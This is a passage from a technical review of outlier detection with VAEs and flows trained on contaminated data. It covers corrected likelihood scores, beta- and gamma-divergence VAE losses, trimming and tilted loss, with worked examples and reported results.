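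By 2025, some researchers doubted that a better density model would help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detection should depend on how likely an input is under the outlier distribution relative to the inlier distribution, and that p(x) gives only the inlier term of this ratio. In its example, inliers come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that matches the inlier distribution exactly reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean far to the left ruins its fit but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because inputs further to the right then always score as more unusual.

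The same paper reports that, among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), a better fit to faces did not consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. The training loss of a diffusion transformer, a much newer model, also failed as an OOD score. Kim and Yoon's 2026 results for flows suggest that raw likelihood is still unreliable on clean data. Researchers have not agreed on a single cause, but they can measure a clean baseline without knowing the cause.

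### Four scores designed to correct VAE likelihoods

Several scores are meant to correct VAE likelihoods without using outlier labels. The signs in the formulas below are chosen so that a higher score means more out-of-distribution.

**De-biased likelihood.** Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, noticed that two images can get different likelihoods even if the VAE reconstructs both perfectly. With a Bernoulli decoder, a perfectly reconstructed black pixel contributes 0 to the log-likelihood and a mid-grey one contributes −0.693. A mid-grey image of 784 pixels therefore loses 543 nats through its brightness alone. The correction removes the value for perfect reconstruction:

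DB(x) = −log p_θ(x) + Σᵢ [xᵢ log xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, between 0 and 1. Other decoders need a different correction term, which for some of them has to be estimated from the training images. Chauhan and colleagues also stretch each image's contrast, setting its 5th percentile of brightness to 0 and its 95th to 1.

**Likelihood regret.** This score measures how much a test image's ELBO would improve if the encoder were tuned to that image alone, with the decoder held fixed:

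LReg(x) = max_q ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; q_φ)

Here q_φ is the trained encoder's distribution over codes, and q is any alternative that the tuned encoder could produce. For an inlier, the trained encoder should already be close to the best choice, so the regret should be small. The score requires tuning the encoder again for every test image, which makes it 50 to 100 times slower to compute than the de-biased likelihood.

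**Likelihood ratio.** For this score, the reference model is a second VAE, the background model, which learns from copies of the training images corrupted with noise:

LRat(x) = log p_background(x) − log p_θ(x)

The noise should destroy the objects in the images but leave general properties, such as the amount of black background, intact so that their influence cancels.

**WAIC.** The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion uses several VAEs trained from different random starting points:

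WAIC(x) = Var_θ[log p_θ(x)] − E_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The average and variance are taken over the VAEs, usually six in these experiments. An input scores high if its likelihood is low on average or varies a lot between models.

None of these corrections targets contamination, and it probably weakens each of them. The de-biasing term depends on the image's brightness, not on whether the training set contained similar images. An encoder trained on some outliers has already learned useful codes for them, which should reduce their regret. Both models in the likelihood ratio learn from the same contaminated images. So do all the VAEs in a WAIC ensemble, which may therefore assign the outliers similar likelihoods.

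On clean data, the corrections help with some datasets much more than others. Chauhan and colleagues reached a perfect AUROC with clothing as inliers and digits as outliers. For a VAE trained on CelebA, their method raised AUROCs across several outlier datasets from 47–79% to 85–88%. For CIFAR-10, the corrected AUROCs were only 37–66%, excluding pure noise, which is easy to detect.

They suspected that CIFAR-10 was too varied, and found that training on a single category, such as ships or frogs, improved the average by 6 to 20 points. They also found that VAEs trained on other datasets gave inliers lower likelihoods when the images were shifted, flipped or rotated. A VAE has to reproduce every pixel in its place, so it works best when objects always appear in the same position, which makes it better suited to brain scans than to holiday photographs.

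### What happens when outliers are added

In *Beyond Clean Training Data*, Li, Kang and Kim tested all four scores on contaminated data to compare them with their own training method. The VAEs had no protection against outliers. In one experiment, the inliers were MNIST digits and the outliers were handwritten letters from EMNIST. If they used all 54,000 training digits, 1% contamination would mean about 550 letters. The test set had 10,000 digits and 14,800 letters. In another, the inliers were CIFAR-10 photographs and the outliers were CelebA faces. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

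| Score | Digits vs letters, clean | 1% | 2% | CIFAR-10 vs faces, clean | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-biased likelihood | 100 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 63 | 58.6 | 56.7 |
| Likelihood regret | 100 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 70 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 76.5 | 74.6 | 45 | 58.0 | 55.9 |
| WAIC | 96 | 74.7 | 73.2 | 40 | 56.9 | 55.2 |

For the de-biased likelihood on digits, the AUROC fell further to 59.2% at 5% contamination and 52.1% at 10%, the latter barely better than guessing. Random variation between training runs cannot explain the drop at low rates, because the standard error over ten runs was only 0.13 points at 1% contamination and 0.21 at 2%.

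The detector fails for very different reasons in the two experiments. At 1% contamination, the de-biased score on digits is 21.9 points short of 100%, and contamination explains essentially all of that shortfall. On CIFAR-10 the shortfall is 41.4 points, but 37 of those remain when the training set contains no faces, so contamination accounts for only 4.4.

Counting the AUROC points lost makes CIFAR-10 models look more resistant to contamination than they are, because a score that starts at 63% can lose only 13 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 100% can lose 50. As a share of this lead over chance, the losses are much closer, at 44% for digits and 34% for CIFAR-10 with 1% contamination, and 49% and 48% with 2%. Across seven pairs of datasets in the same study, the de-biased score lost between 27% and 44% of its lead at 1% contamination. In one pair, the inliers were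 ImageNet-1k and the outliers were iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The AUROC for this pair fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%, but that is more than a quarter of the lead.

The VAE probably learned the letters only partly when the training data contained few of them. For a perfect model of the mixture, the log(1/ε) penalty on outliers is already tiny at 1% contamination, so detection should be nearly as bad there as at 10%. But the VAE's AUROC on digits fell by another 26 points between those rates.

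The clean and contaminated results may not be directly comparable, because they come from separate tables and the models or settings behind them may have differed. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood ratio and WAIC appear to improve by 13 and 17 points when 1% of the training data are faces, and there is no obvious reason for contamination to help that much. A difference in models or settings could matter for a loss as small as the de-biased score's 4.4 points, but it is less likely to explain the 21.9-point loss on digits.

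The clean result of 100% on digits is also surprisingly high. If the detector could only guess on the letter O, one of 26 letters, its AUROC could not exceed about 98%. The VAE may be detecting differences in how the two collections were processed, which it could not rely on in a real application.

A more serious limitation is that the contaminating samples and the test outliers always come from the same dataset. Li, Kang and Kim added letters to the training digits and tested the model on letters, and did the same with clothing. The experiments therefore don't show whether a few letters in the training set would make the detector miss clothing. A flexible model might learn letters as another familiar group and still flag clothing, whereas a simpler one might spread its density over a wide region and miss both. This difference would matter to a hospital that mainly wants to detect tumours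 but has a few scans of old strokes in its training data.

### Diagnosing a weak detector

If experts can check part of the training set, one can train a clean baseline on the samples they approve. It should be compared with a second model trained on the same number of unchecked samples, since a smaller training set may itself hurt detection. For example, if radiologists check 1,000 scans and approve 930, the second model should be trained on 930 unchecked scans. Both models must use the same architecture, decoder, image processing and score. Each should be trained several times, because results can vary a lot between runs. For the Gaussian decoder on digits against letters, Csiszárik and colleagues found a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs.

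If the baseline is poor, the model or the score is the first thing to change. If the baseline is good but the model trained on unchecked data does much worse, contamination is the likely cause. When nobody can check the data, a similar public dataset can provide a substitute baseline, although it may differ from the baseline for the original data.

One can replace 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the checked samples with known outliers, which keeps the training set the same size, and retrain the model at each rate. The test outliers should include new examples of the injected type and at least one type that was never injected. If detection gets worse only for the injected type, the model has learned that type. If it gets worse for both, contamination has harmed detection more generally.

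Injecting outliers into unchecked data is less informative, because a small effect can mean either that contamination does little harm or that most of the harm has already happened. In the digit experiment, the first 1% of letters lowered the de-biased score's performance by 21.9 points, and the second 1% lowered it by only 2.4. Someone who added 1% of letters to data that already contained 1% might conclude that the detector was robust. Extrapolating linearly from the results at 1% and 2% would put the clean baseline at 80.5%, nearly 20 points too low.

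**Counting outliers among generated samples** helps distinguish contamination from the likelihood failure that occurs even with clean training data. As the Gaussian example showed, a model can assign high density to inputs that it practically never generates. A CIFAR-10 model can therefore give house numbers high likelihood without generating any. If it does generate them, its training data probably included some.

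Counting the outliers a model generates requires a large enough sample. If 5% of its images are outliers, a set of ten will contain none about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 will contain about 50 on average. A classifier can do the counting, as in Lai and colleagues' experiment with masked faces, but its errors matter when outliers are rare. A classifier that mistakes 2% of inliers for outliers would give a contamination rate of 2% where there is none, so it should also be run on images from the clean baseline model. Finding no outliers doesn't rule out an effect of contamination, because a model may reconstruct outliers well without generating many of them.

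Plotting histograms of the scores helps explain an AUROC of 50%, which can arise in two ways. The outliers' scores may overlap completely with the inliers', or half the outliers may score above every inlier and half below. In the second case, flagging both extremes would separate the outliers from the inliers.

Plotting separate score histograms for new inliers, the outliers injected into the training set, and new outliers of the same type helps show why detection fails. If the outliers already score as more normal than the inliers under the clean baseline, the likelihood itself causes the failure. If the outliers start out well separated but their scores move towards those of the inliers as the contamination rate rises, the model is learning them. If the scores of the injected outliers move but those of new outliers do not, the model has memorised individual images and can still detect new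 outliers of that type.

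## Replacing the likelihood term with a robust divergence

When contamination limits a detector and the training set can't be cleaned, the next thing to change is the training criterion. Akrami and colleagues built into the VAE one of the statistical criteria that limit the influence of unlikely samples. It uses a robust divergence, a measure of distance between distributions whose minimiser moves little when a few outliers enter the data.

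### The β-divergence

Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones proposed this measure in 1998 as the "density power divergence". For a data distribution g and a model f, it is

D_β(g ‖ f) = (1/β) ∫ g^(1+β) − ((1+β)/β) ∫ g f^β + ∫ f^(1+β)

The positive number β is the robustness parameter. It has nothing to do with the β of the "β-VAE", a model that multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a constant. As β approaches zero, (f^β − 1)/β approaches log f and the β-divergence becomes the ordinary KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Approaches for Motor-Imagery BCI Systems*, a review of methods for decoding brain signals, uses the same formula divided by 1 + β, which rescales the loss without changing the best-fitting model. (One version of Akrami and colleagues' preprint prints the middle term with the wrong sign and exponent. The form above is consistent with the loss they derive from it.)

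The first integral does not involve the model. Dropping it, and adding a constant, leaves the β-cross-entropy:

H_β(g, f) = −((1+β)/β) ∫ g (f^β − 1) + ∫ f^(1+β)

With real data, the integral over g becomes an average over training samples. Under maximum likelihood, a sample x contributes the gradient of log f(x). Here its contribution is

(1 + β) · f(x)^β · ∇log f(x)

The criterion therefore multiplies each sample's gradient by an influence weight of (1 + β) f(x)^β. For small β, this weight is nearly exp(−β × loss), where the loss is −log f(x) in nats. The remaining integral, ∫ f^(1+β), is a correction that doesn't depend on any one sample. Without it, a Gaussian with an adjustable variance could improve its score indefinitely by shrinking onto a single data point.

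*Robust Significance Analysis of Microarrays by Minimum β-Divergence Method*, which applies the idea to measurements of gene activity, fits a Gaussian by repeating two steps. The first gives each measurement x the weight exp(−β(x − m)²/(2s²)), where m and s² are the current mean and variance. The second computes a new weighted mean and variance, then multiplies the variance by 1 + β because giving the tails less weight makes it too small.

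For the earlier mixture of 90% inliers around 0 and 10% outliers around 10, maximum likelihood gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 10. Starting from that fit with β = 0.5, one round of reweighting moves the mean to 0.20 and the variance to 4.6, and the next moves them to 0.03 and 1.5. They settle at almost exactly 0 and 1, the values for clean data. The log-density at the centre of the outliers falls from −6.1 to about −50.9 nats, so a detector could easily flag the outliers.

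The result depends on where the procedure starts. If it had started at mean 10 and variance 1, the outliers would have received nearly all the weight, and the estimate would have stayed there.

### From the divergence to a VAE loss

Maximising the reconstruction term of the ELBO amounts to minimising a KL divergence between the training data and the decoder's distribution. Akrami and colleagues replace that divergence with the β-divergence and leave the other KL term, which compares the encoder's codes with the prior, as it was. For a single image x, the new objective is

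β-ELBO(x) = E_q[((1+β)/β) (p(x|z)^β − 1) − ∫ p(x′|z)^(1+β) dx′] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x′ runs over every image the decoder could produce. In practice one code per image is enough to estimate the average, and training costs about as much as for an ordinary VAE.

For binary images, the decoder gives each of the D pixels a probability p_d of being white. The two quantities in the formula are then products over pixels:

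- p(x|z)^β = ∏ [x_d p_d^β + (1 − x_d)(1 − p_d)^β]
- ∫ p(x′|z)^(1+β) dx′ = ∏ [p_d^(1+β) + (1 − p_d)^(1+β)]

With a Gaussian decoder of fixed standard deviation σ, the integral is a constant and can be ignored. The other part is

p(x|z)^β = (2πσ²)^(−βD/2) · exp(−β‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²))

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The Gaussian influence weight falls exponentially with squared error. An image that the model reconstructs very badly therefore has almost no pull, whereas under plain squared error it would have the strongest.

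The new objective also limits how much any one image can lower its value. With β = 0.01, an image with a reconstruction loss of 300 nats contributes about −96 to the objective instead of −300, and no binary image can contribute less than about −102, however badly the model fits it. A drawback is that the β-ELBO, despite its name, is not a lower bound on log p(x). Akrami and colleagues use it only for training and detect outliers by reconstruction error.

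### How much influence each image keeps

Suppose an inlier has a reconstruction loss of 100 nats and an outlier has a loss of 300. These values are only illustrative, though plausible for small binary images. The last column shows the outliers' share of the total influence weight when they make up 10% of the training set.

| β | Inlier's weight | Outlier's weight | Outliers' share of the weight |
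|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 8.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The weights shrink the reconstruction term but not the KL term. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty is effectively 2.7 times as strong as usual for the inlier and 20 times as strong for the outlier. Encoding the outlier accurately therefore does little to reduce the loss, while the KL term still penalises codes far from the prior, so the encoder should give the outlier a code typical of the inliers. The decoder then turns that code into something like an inlier. This would explain why Akrami and colleagues' robust VAE, trained with β = 0.005, turned noise images into digit-like ones.

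A large β also reduces the weight of the inliers. An untrained decoder that gives every pixel a probability of one half has a loss of 543 nats on any binary image of 784 pixels. Every image therefore starts with a weight of about 0.004 at β = 0.01 and about 0.00002 at β = 0.02. The KL term can then dominate before the model has learned anything, and the encoder may stop passing on information about the image. Raising β gradually from zero would avoid this problem, but the model might learn some of the outliers while β is small.

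At the start of training, the weights don't distinguish inliers from outliers. They begin to do so only after training has lowered the loss on the inliers, which influence the model more because they are more numerous. The method therefore depends on the inlier-memorization effect.

### Why β must shrink as images grow

The loss is a sum over pixels, so quadrupling the number of pixels at the same loss per pixel raises the inlier's loss from 100 to 400 nats and the outlier's from 300 to 1,200. At β = 0.01, their weights fall from 0.37 and 0.05 to 0.018 and 0.000006, and the model learns very little from either. Dividing β by four restores the original weights. A value of β reported in a paper therefore can't be interpreted without the image size and the decoder's noise model.

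*Brain Lesion Detection Using a Robust Variational Autoencoder and Transfer Learning* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that takes three kinds of MRI image at 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values in total. With σ = 1 and β = 0.01, the constant in front of the Gaussian weight is about 10^−49. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the reconstruction term would have no gradient.

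Leaving out the constant would still leave a second problem. Even when a Gaussian decoder's noise model is exactly right, the losses of inliers vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(D/2) nats, or about 20 nats for 784 pixels. The β of 0.5 that worked well for single measurements would give two normal images whose losses differ by one standard deviation weights that differ by a factor of about 20,000, so the model would learn from only a few images.

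### Digits with letters, and shoes with other clothing

In their main test, Akrami and colleagues replaced some MNIST digits with EMNIST letters, rounded every pixel to black or white, and used the Bernoulli loss. The encoder and decoder each had one hidden layer of 400 units. They varied β from 0.001 to 0.02 and measured how much larger the reconstruction error was for letters than for digits.

With 10% letters, β = 0.01 worked best. The model reconstructed digits well but did not reproduce the letters. Almost any β below 0.01 did about equally well when there were few letters, but only values close to 0.01 gave the best results when there were many. Above 0.01, performance fell regardless of the contamination rate. The reason may be that outliers keep nearly all their influence at β = 0.001, while inliers have lost most of theirs at 0.02, as in the illustrative weights above.

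With a threshold on squared error, the robust VAE detected letters better than the ordinary VAE at every contamination rate tested, and its advantage grew with the rate. This is what we would expect if the criterion counteracts contamination rather than just improving the model generally. However, the measure used to compare values of β requires knowing which images are letters, so performance at the best β is an upper limit on what someone with unlabelled data could expect.

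They repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, using shoes and sneakers as inliers and other clothing as outliers, and found similar behaviour. These pictures contain many shades of grey, so they used the Gaussian loss in the main version. They also tried the Bernoulli loss, noting that treating grey levels as probabilities is common but that its theoretical basis is unclear.

To choose β without labels, they made fake outliers from random noise and looked at how the trained model reconstructed them. A robust model should turn noise into something that looks like its own generated samples, in this case shoes. With 10% contamination, the results were:

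- At β = 0.0003, the reconstructed noise looked different from the generated samples.
- At 0.0005, the two began to look alike.
- At 0.0007, they were indistinguishable, and the samples were still varied.
- At 0.0009, the model produced the same picture regardless of the input.

The value chosen without labels, 0.0007, matched the best value found using labels. This is encouraging, but noise is an easy outlier to detect. A model might reject noise and still reconstruct handbags, which share smooth surfaces and sharp outlines with shoes. The check also relied on a person judging pictures by eye.

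*A robust variational autoencoder using beta divergence* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, describes β in its abstract as "automatically-adjusted" and says that the tuning method makes the model completely unsupervised. The preprint left automating this tuning to future work and suggested that ideas from adversarial training might help.

### A value of β that the formula does not explain

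The best β for shoes was less than a tenth of the best β for digits, although both kinds of image have 784 pixels. The preprint sets σ = 1 in the Gaussian formula. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the Bernoulli version of the experiment requires, then at β = 0.0007 the formula barely down-weights outliers.

Take the errors used earlier, 0.1 per pixel for an inlier and 0.5 for an outlier. The squared errors are 7.84 and 196, and the part of the influence weight that depends on the image is:

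- inlier: exp(−0.0007 × 7.84/2) = 0.997
- outlier: exp(−0.0007 × 196/2) = 0.934

Outliers that make up 10% of the data would still have 9.4% of the weight. Even an image with every pixel as wrong as possible would keep 76% of the weight of a perfectly reconstructed one. With β = 0.0007, two images' losses would have to differ by more than 1,400 nats for one to get about a third of the other's weight, but the largest possible difference with these settings is 392 nats.

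The constant in the formula multiplies every image's reconstruction term by 0.60, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger by a factor of about 1.7. A stronger penalty discourages the encoding of unusual details, so it might account for part of the reported robustness. But this factor rises only from 1.2 to 1.9 between β = 0.0003 and β = 0.0009, which seems too small a change to explain why the model goes from reproducing noise to giving the same output for every input.

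A smaller σ would explain much more. With σ = 0.18, the inlier's weight would be about seven times the outlier's, close to the ratio for digits at β = 0.01. Stretching the pixel values over a wider range would have a similar effect. According to the preprint, setting σ = 1 involves no loss of generality, but that holds only if one also divides the pixel values by the original σ.

The reported pictures may still be correct, but copying β = 0.0007 and σ = 1 into new code may produce something very close to an ordinary VAE. Printing the influence weights for a few batches would reveal this. If the weights are all nearly equal, the criterion isn't downweighting outliers, and if they are all close to zero, the model isn't learning to reconstruct anything.

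### Simulated and real brain lesions

The robust VAE's most striking result is on simulated brain lesions, where it reached a pixel-wise AUROC of 85%, against 20% for the ordinary VAE. Akrami and colleagues trained both models on 20 slices from each of 107 people. They also simulated lost data by darkening strips five pixels thick in 10% of the images, and the robust model reproduced neither the lesions nor the strips.

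They then used data from real stroke patients, 21 for training and three for testing. The robust VAE again left the lesions out of its reconstructions, but the reconstructions were worse than with simulated lesions, which they attribute to the small, noisy and variable dataset. They report an AUROC only for the simulated lesions.

In the 2020 study, Akrami and colleagues tested a VAE on real lesions. They had trained it mainly on people with head injuries, whose scans had few lesions. It reached an AUROC of 75% on 20 patients from BRATS, a collection of brain tumour scans made under different conditions. They then used 20 other BRATS patients to adapt the models in two ways, by retraining from scratch on the old and new scans together and by updating the existing model on the new scans alone.

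| Training | Ordinary VAE | Robust VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on old and new scans | 90% | 92% |
| Updated on new scans only | 82% | 93% |

When they retrained from scratch, the robust criterion gained only two points, compared with 65 for simulated lesions. With 20 test patients and a single figure for each model, two points could easily be chance. The ordinary VAE also improved after training on scans that contained tumours, from 75% to 90%. It presumably learned from the new scans what healthy tissue looked like under the new conditions, and this benefit outweighed the harm from the tumours in them. Discarding contaminated data can therefore be a mistake when no other data match the test scans.

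The gap is larger, at 11 points, when the models were updated on tumour patients alone. Similarly, the robust model's advantage in the digit experiment grew with contamination. But it's less obvious why the method should work here. The influence weight applies to a whole image, so down-weighting a scan with a tumour also down-weights its healthy tissue, and if nearly every patient has a tumour, there are few clean scans to favour. The researchers conjecture that lesions are rare and appear in different places in different people. If so, most scans show healthy tissue at any given spot, and a model can learn normal anatomy even if no patient is entirely healthy.

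β was chosen on validation data to stop the model from reconstructing lesions. This requires knowing where the lesions are, so the gains did not come from a fully unsupervised method.

### Weights for each column, and the γ-divergence

Multiplying probabilities over every pixel makes β so sensitive to image size. *Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with Beta Divergence* (2020), which extends the method to tables with both numbers and categories, instead adds up a separate β-term for each column. Each entry then has its own weight, and β doesn't need to shrink as columns are added. The study finds that an ordinary VAE gets worse with as little as 1% contamination. It chooses β by AUROC on held-out data, which again requires labels.

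Separate weights protect against a different kind of error, such as one absurd blood pressure in a patient's record. The model can ignore that entry and still learn from the rest. Separate weights are less effective against a sample that is slightly odd everywhere. An outlier with a loss of 300 nats spread evenly over 784 pixels has a loss of only 0.38 nats per pixel. Even with β = 1, each pixel would have a weight of 0.68, compared with 0.88 for an inlier whose total loss is 100 nats.

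The γ-divergence removes the common factor in another way. It takes logarithms of the two integrals in the cross-entropy:

H_γ(g, f) = −(1/γ) log ∫ g f^γ + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ f^(1+γ)

The logarithm divides each sample's weight f(x)^γ by the average weight. In the earlier example with 10% outliers and γ = 0.01, inliers would have a weight of 1.09 instead of 0.37, and outliers 0.15 instead of 0.05. The ratio between the two weights is the same, but the reconstruction term for inliers keeps its normal strength relative to the KL term. The first part of this formula is also a tilted loss, which weights samples by an exponential of their loss.

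An implementation of the γ-divergence has to average the likelihoods, each raised to the power γ, over a batch of images before taking the logarithm. If it takes the logarithm for each image separately, the logarithm undoes the power, leaving the ordinary log-likelihood and no protection from outliers. Akrami and colleagues give a γ version of their model in a supplement, but their main experiments use the β-divergence.

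*Unified Robust Semi-Supervised Variational Autoencoder* handles outliers and wrong labels together by combining a robust divergence with a model of how labels get corrupted. A 2026 method applies robust divergences to diffusion models.

### When outliers are easy to model

The influence weight depends on how well the model fits an image, not on where the image came from. If the outliers have lower loss than the inliers, the outliers get more weight.

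Robust weights can favor the contamination, for example if house numbers are mixed into CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow on clean CIFAR-10 data, and it gave house numbers an average log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than photographs. If a robust criterion used weights based on those likelihoods, with β = 0.001, a typical house number would have nearly ten times the weight of a typical photograph. House numbers making up 10% of the training set would then receive just over half of the total weight. A VAE's weights depend on its reconstruction loss instead of the full likelihood, so the numbers would differ, but simple images are usually easy to reconstruct as well.

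The reverse problem affects unusual inliers. A healthy brain with rare anatomy may have a loss of 200 nats, compared with 100 for most healthy brains. At β = 0.01 its weight is 0.14 instead of 0.37, so the model learns less about such brains and becomes more likely to flag them. Reducing β would help these patients but would also let real outliers influence training more.

Low weights also do not last if the model starts to learn the outliers. If an outlier's loss falls from 300 to 120 nats, its weight at β = 0.01 rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the model then learns it faster. The risk is greatest when the outliers look alike, because learning one lowers the loss of the others.

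A flexible enough model can minimize the β-divergence by learning the outliers. Both the β-divergence and the KL divergence are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so if a model can match P_train exactly, outliers included, doing so minimizes either divergence. The robust fit succeeded in the one-dimensional example because a single Gaussian cannot cover both clusters. A mixture of two Gaussians could have minimized the β-divergence by reproducing the contaminated data perfectly.

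In a VAE, the KL term penalizes encoding outliers, but the penalty may be too small to prevent it. At β = 0.01, reducing an outlier's loss from 300 to 100 nats improves the robust objective by about 32 nats, compared with 200 for the ordinary ELBO. Setting aside a tenth of the latent space for outliers can add as little as 2.3 nats to the KL term for each one, so encoding them can still improve the objective. The robust criterion makes the model slower to learn outliers, so it is most likely to work when the network is small, training stops early, and the outliers are few, varied and hard to reconstruct.

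## Leaving out samples with high loss

The β-divergence weights each sample according to its likelihood under the model. A more direct approach is to ignore the samples with the highest training loss or give them less weight. This works with any model that computes a loss for each sample.

### Trimming

Trimming drops a fixed share of the samples. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, write the objective as a double minimum:

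min over θ, min over S with |S| = αn, of Σ_{i∈S} ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of sample i, n is the number of samples, and α is the share to keep. The minimum is over both the network weights θ and the subset S. With squared error, this is the old statistical method of least trimmed squares. Finding the exact minimum is hard even for linear regression, so Shen and Sanghavi alternate between choosing the αn samples with the lowest loss from all n and training on only those samples.

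They prove that this works for linear regression when some of the outputs are wrong. If α is below the true share of clean samples, and that share is large enough, each round at least halves the distance to the correct parameters, apart from a noise term that more data does not remove. If the data mix several linear relationships, the procedure converges to one that it starts close to, provided that more than a share α of the samples follow it. Only a majority can meet this condition when α is above one half, so choosing such an α assumes that inliers are the majority.

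Trimming too many samples removes inliers from the training data. If 500 of 10,000 training samples are outliers and the user trims 10%, at least 500 of the 1,000 discarded samples are inliers. These are the inliers the model fits worst, such as healthy brains with rare anatomy.

### Tilting

The tilted loss discounts samples gradually instead of dropping them. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define it as

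R(t) = (1/t) · log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(tℓᵢ)]

The tilted loss approaches the mean loss as t approaches zero, the highest loss as t becomes large and positive, and the lowest loss as t becomes large and negative. A negative t suits contaminated data because it gives samples with high loss less weight.

The weights follow from the chain rule. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential gives t·exp(tℓᵢ)·∇ℓᵢ. The factors t and 1/n cancel, leaving

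∇R(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(tℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tℓⱼ)

If the loss ℓ is a VAE's reconstruction loss, −log p(x|z), then exp(tℓ) equals p(x|z)^(−t). Setting t = −β gives p(x|z)^β, the same factor that the β-divergence uses. As with the γ-divergence, dividing the weights by their total keeps them from all shrinking towards zero, which would stall training.

The tilted loss lacks the β-divergence's correction integral, so a Gaussian's variance should stay fixed to keep the Gaussian from shrinking onto one sample. Trimming is less prone to this because the Gaussian would have to shrink onto αn samples at once.

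Like the γ-divergence, the tilted loss gives no protection when a batch has only one sample. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, therefore drop the logarithm, so each sample has the unnormalised weight exp(tℓ). They tested this on a stream of points, with 90% inliers near one line and 10% outliers near a parallel line four units higher. With t = −0.5, the fit settled close to the inlier line. But for a VAE, the unnormalised weights bring back the stalling problem.

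In a drug-discovery regression task, Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the target values with random numbers. With t = −2, the error on clean test data was 1.10, compared with 2.83 for ordinary training and 1.07 for training on the clean samples alone. They point out that random noise has no structure, so the pattern in the clean data can emerge even when most samples are noisy. However, a model can learn structured contamination, such as masked faces. Their value of t would also not suit a VAE, because a sample whose loss is 10 nats higher than another's would get a weight nearly 500 million times smaller.

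### One batch under three criteria

In an example batch of ten images, the eight inliers have losses of 90, 93, 96, 99, 101, 104, 107 and 110 nats. A complex outlier has a loss of 300 nats, and a simple outlier has a loss of 60 nats. The table shows each image's weight in the gradient.

| Image | Loss | Plain mean | 20% trimming | Tilted loss, t = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple outlier | 60 | 10% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
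| Best-fitted inlier | 90 | 10% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Six other inliers | 93–107 | 10% each | 12.5% each | 8.4–11.2% each |
| Worst-fitted inlier | 110 | 10% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Complex outlier | 300 | 10% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Both outliers together | | 20% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| Value of the criterion | | 116 | 93.8 | 98.5 |

Both robust criteria suppress the complex outlier but give the simple one more weight than the plain mean does. Trimming removes as many images as there are outliers, but it discards the inlier with a loss of 110 instead of the simple outlier, which has the lowest loss in the batch.

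The tilted loss does worse here. It gives the two outliers slightly more total weight than ordinary training does, and the simple outlier's weight grows as its loss falls. If that loss falls to 40 while the others stay the same, the simple outlier's weight rises to 29%. A stronger tilt doesn't help, because at t = −0.1 the simple outlier would get 85% of the weight from the start. Someone who expects simple outliers, such as blank scans among brain images, should therefore remove them by some other means before training.

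### A flow that discards low-density samples

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection by Robust Density Estimation* (Liu, Tan and Zhou, 2022) applies trimming to Real NVP, a normalizing flow. At each update, the method computes the density of every sample in the batch, discards the fraction ε with the lowest density, and averages the gradients of the rest.

The gradient of −log p(x) is −∇p(x)/p(x). This can be very large when p(x) is tiny, so a few low-density samples can dominate an update. Outliers that remain after trimming have higher densities, which limits their gradients. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the average gradient is at most proportional to ε times a bound on how fast the density changes with the network's weights.

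The argument is weaker for outliers that cluster, because a flow can assign the cluster a high density. Liu and colleagues show this on data with inliers in two crescents and 5% contamination. Trimming alone handled scattered outliers but not a tight cluster. They therefore added spectral normalization, which rescales the flow's weight matrices so that none can stretch its input by more than a chosen factor. This makes the density smoother, and the combined method, Robust Real NVP, worked in both cases.

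The gains on real data were smaller. The robust flow had an average AUROC of 85.4% over 16 tabular datasets, compared with 81.6% for the ordinary flow. More than half of the improvement came from two datasets, Musk and Shuttle. Isolation forest, a much simpler method that separates samples by random splits, averaged 84.1%.

In another test, the inliers came from one CIFAR-10 category, with 10% contamination, and the flows received 128 features from a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels. When the outliers came from all the other categories, the robust flow averaged 77.9% and the ordinary flow 76.7%. When the outliers came from a single category, both did about ten points worse, at 67.6% and 66.3%. The robust flow led by only about one point in both cases. The comparison includes no flow trained on clean data, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall was due to contamination.

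Liu and colleagues found that performance changed little when they assumed contamination rates from 5% to 20%, with a true rate of 10%. But the method gained little even at the correct rate, so this is weak evidence that it tolerates a wrong estimate.

### Why models fit inliers first

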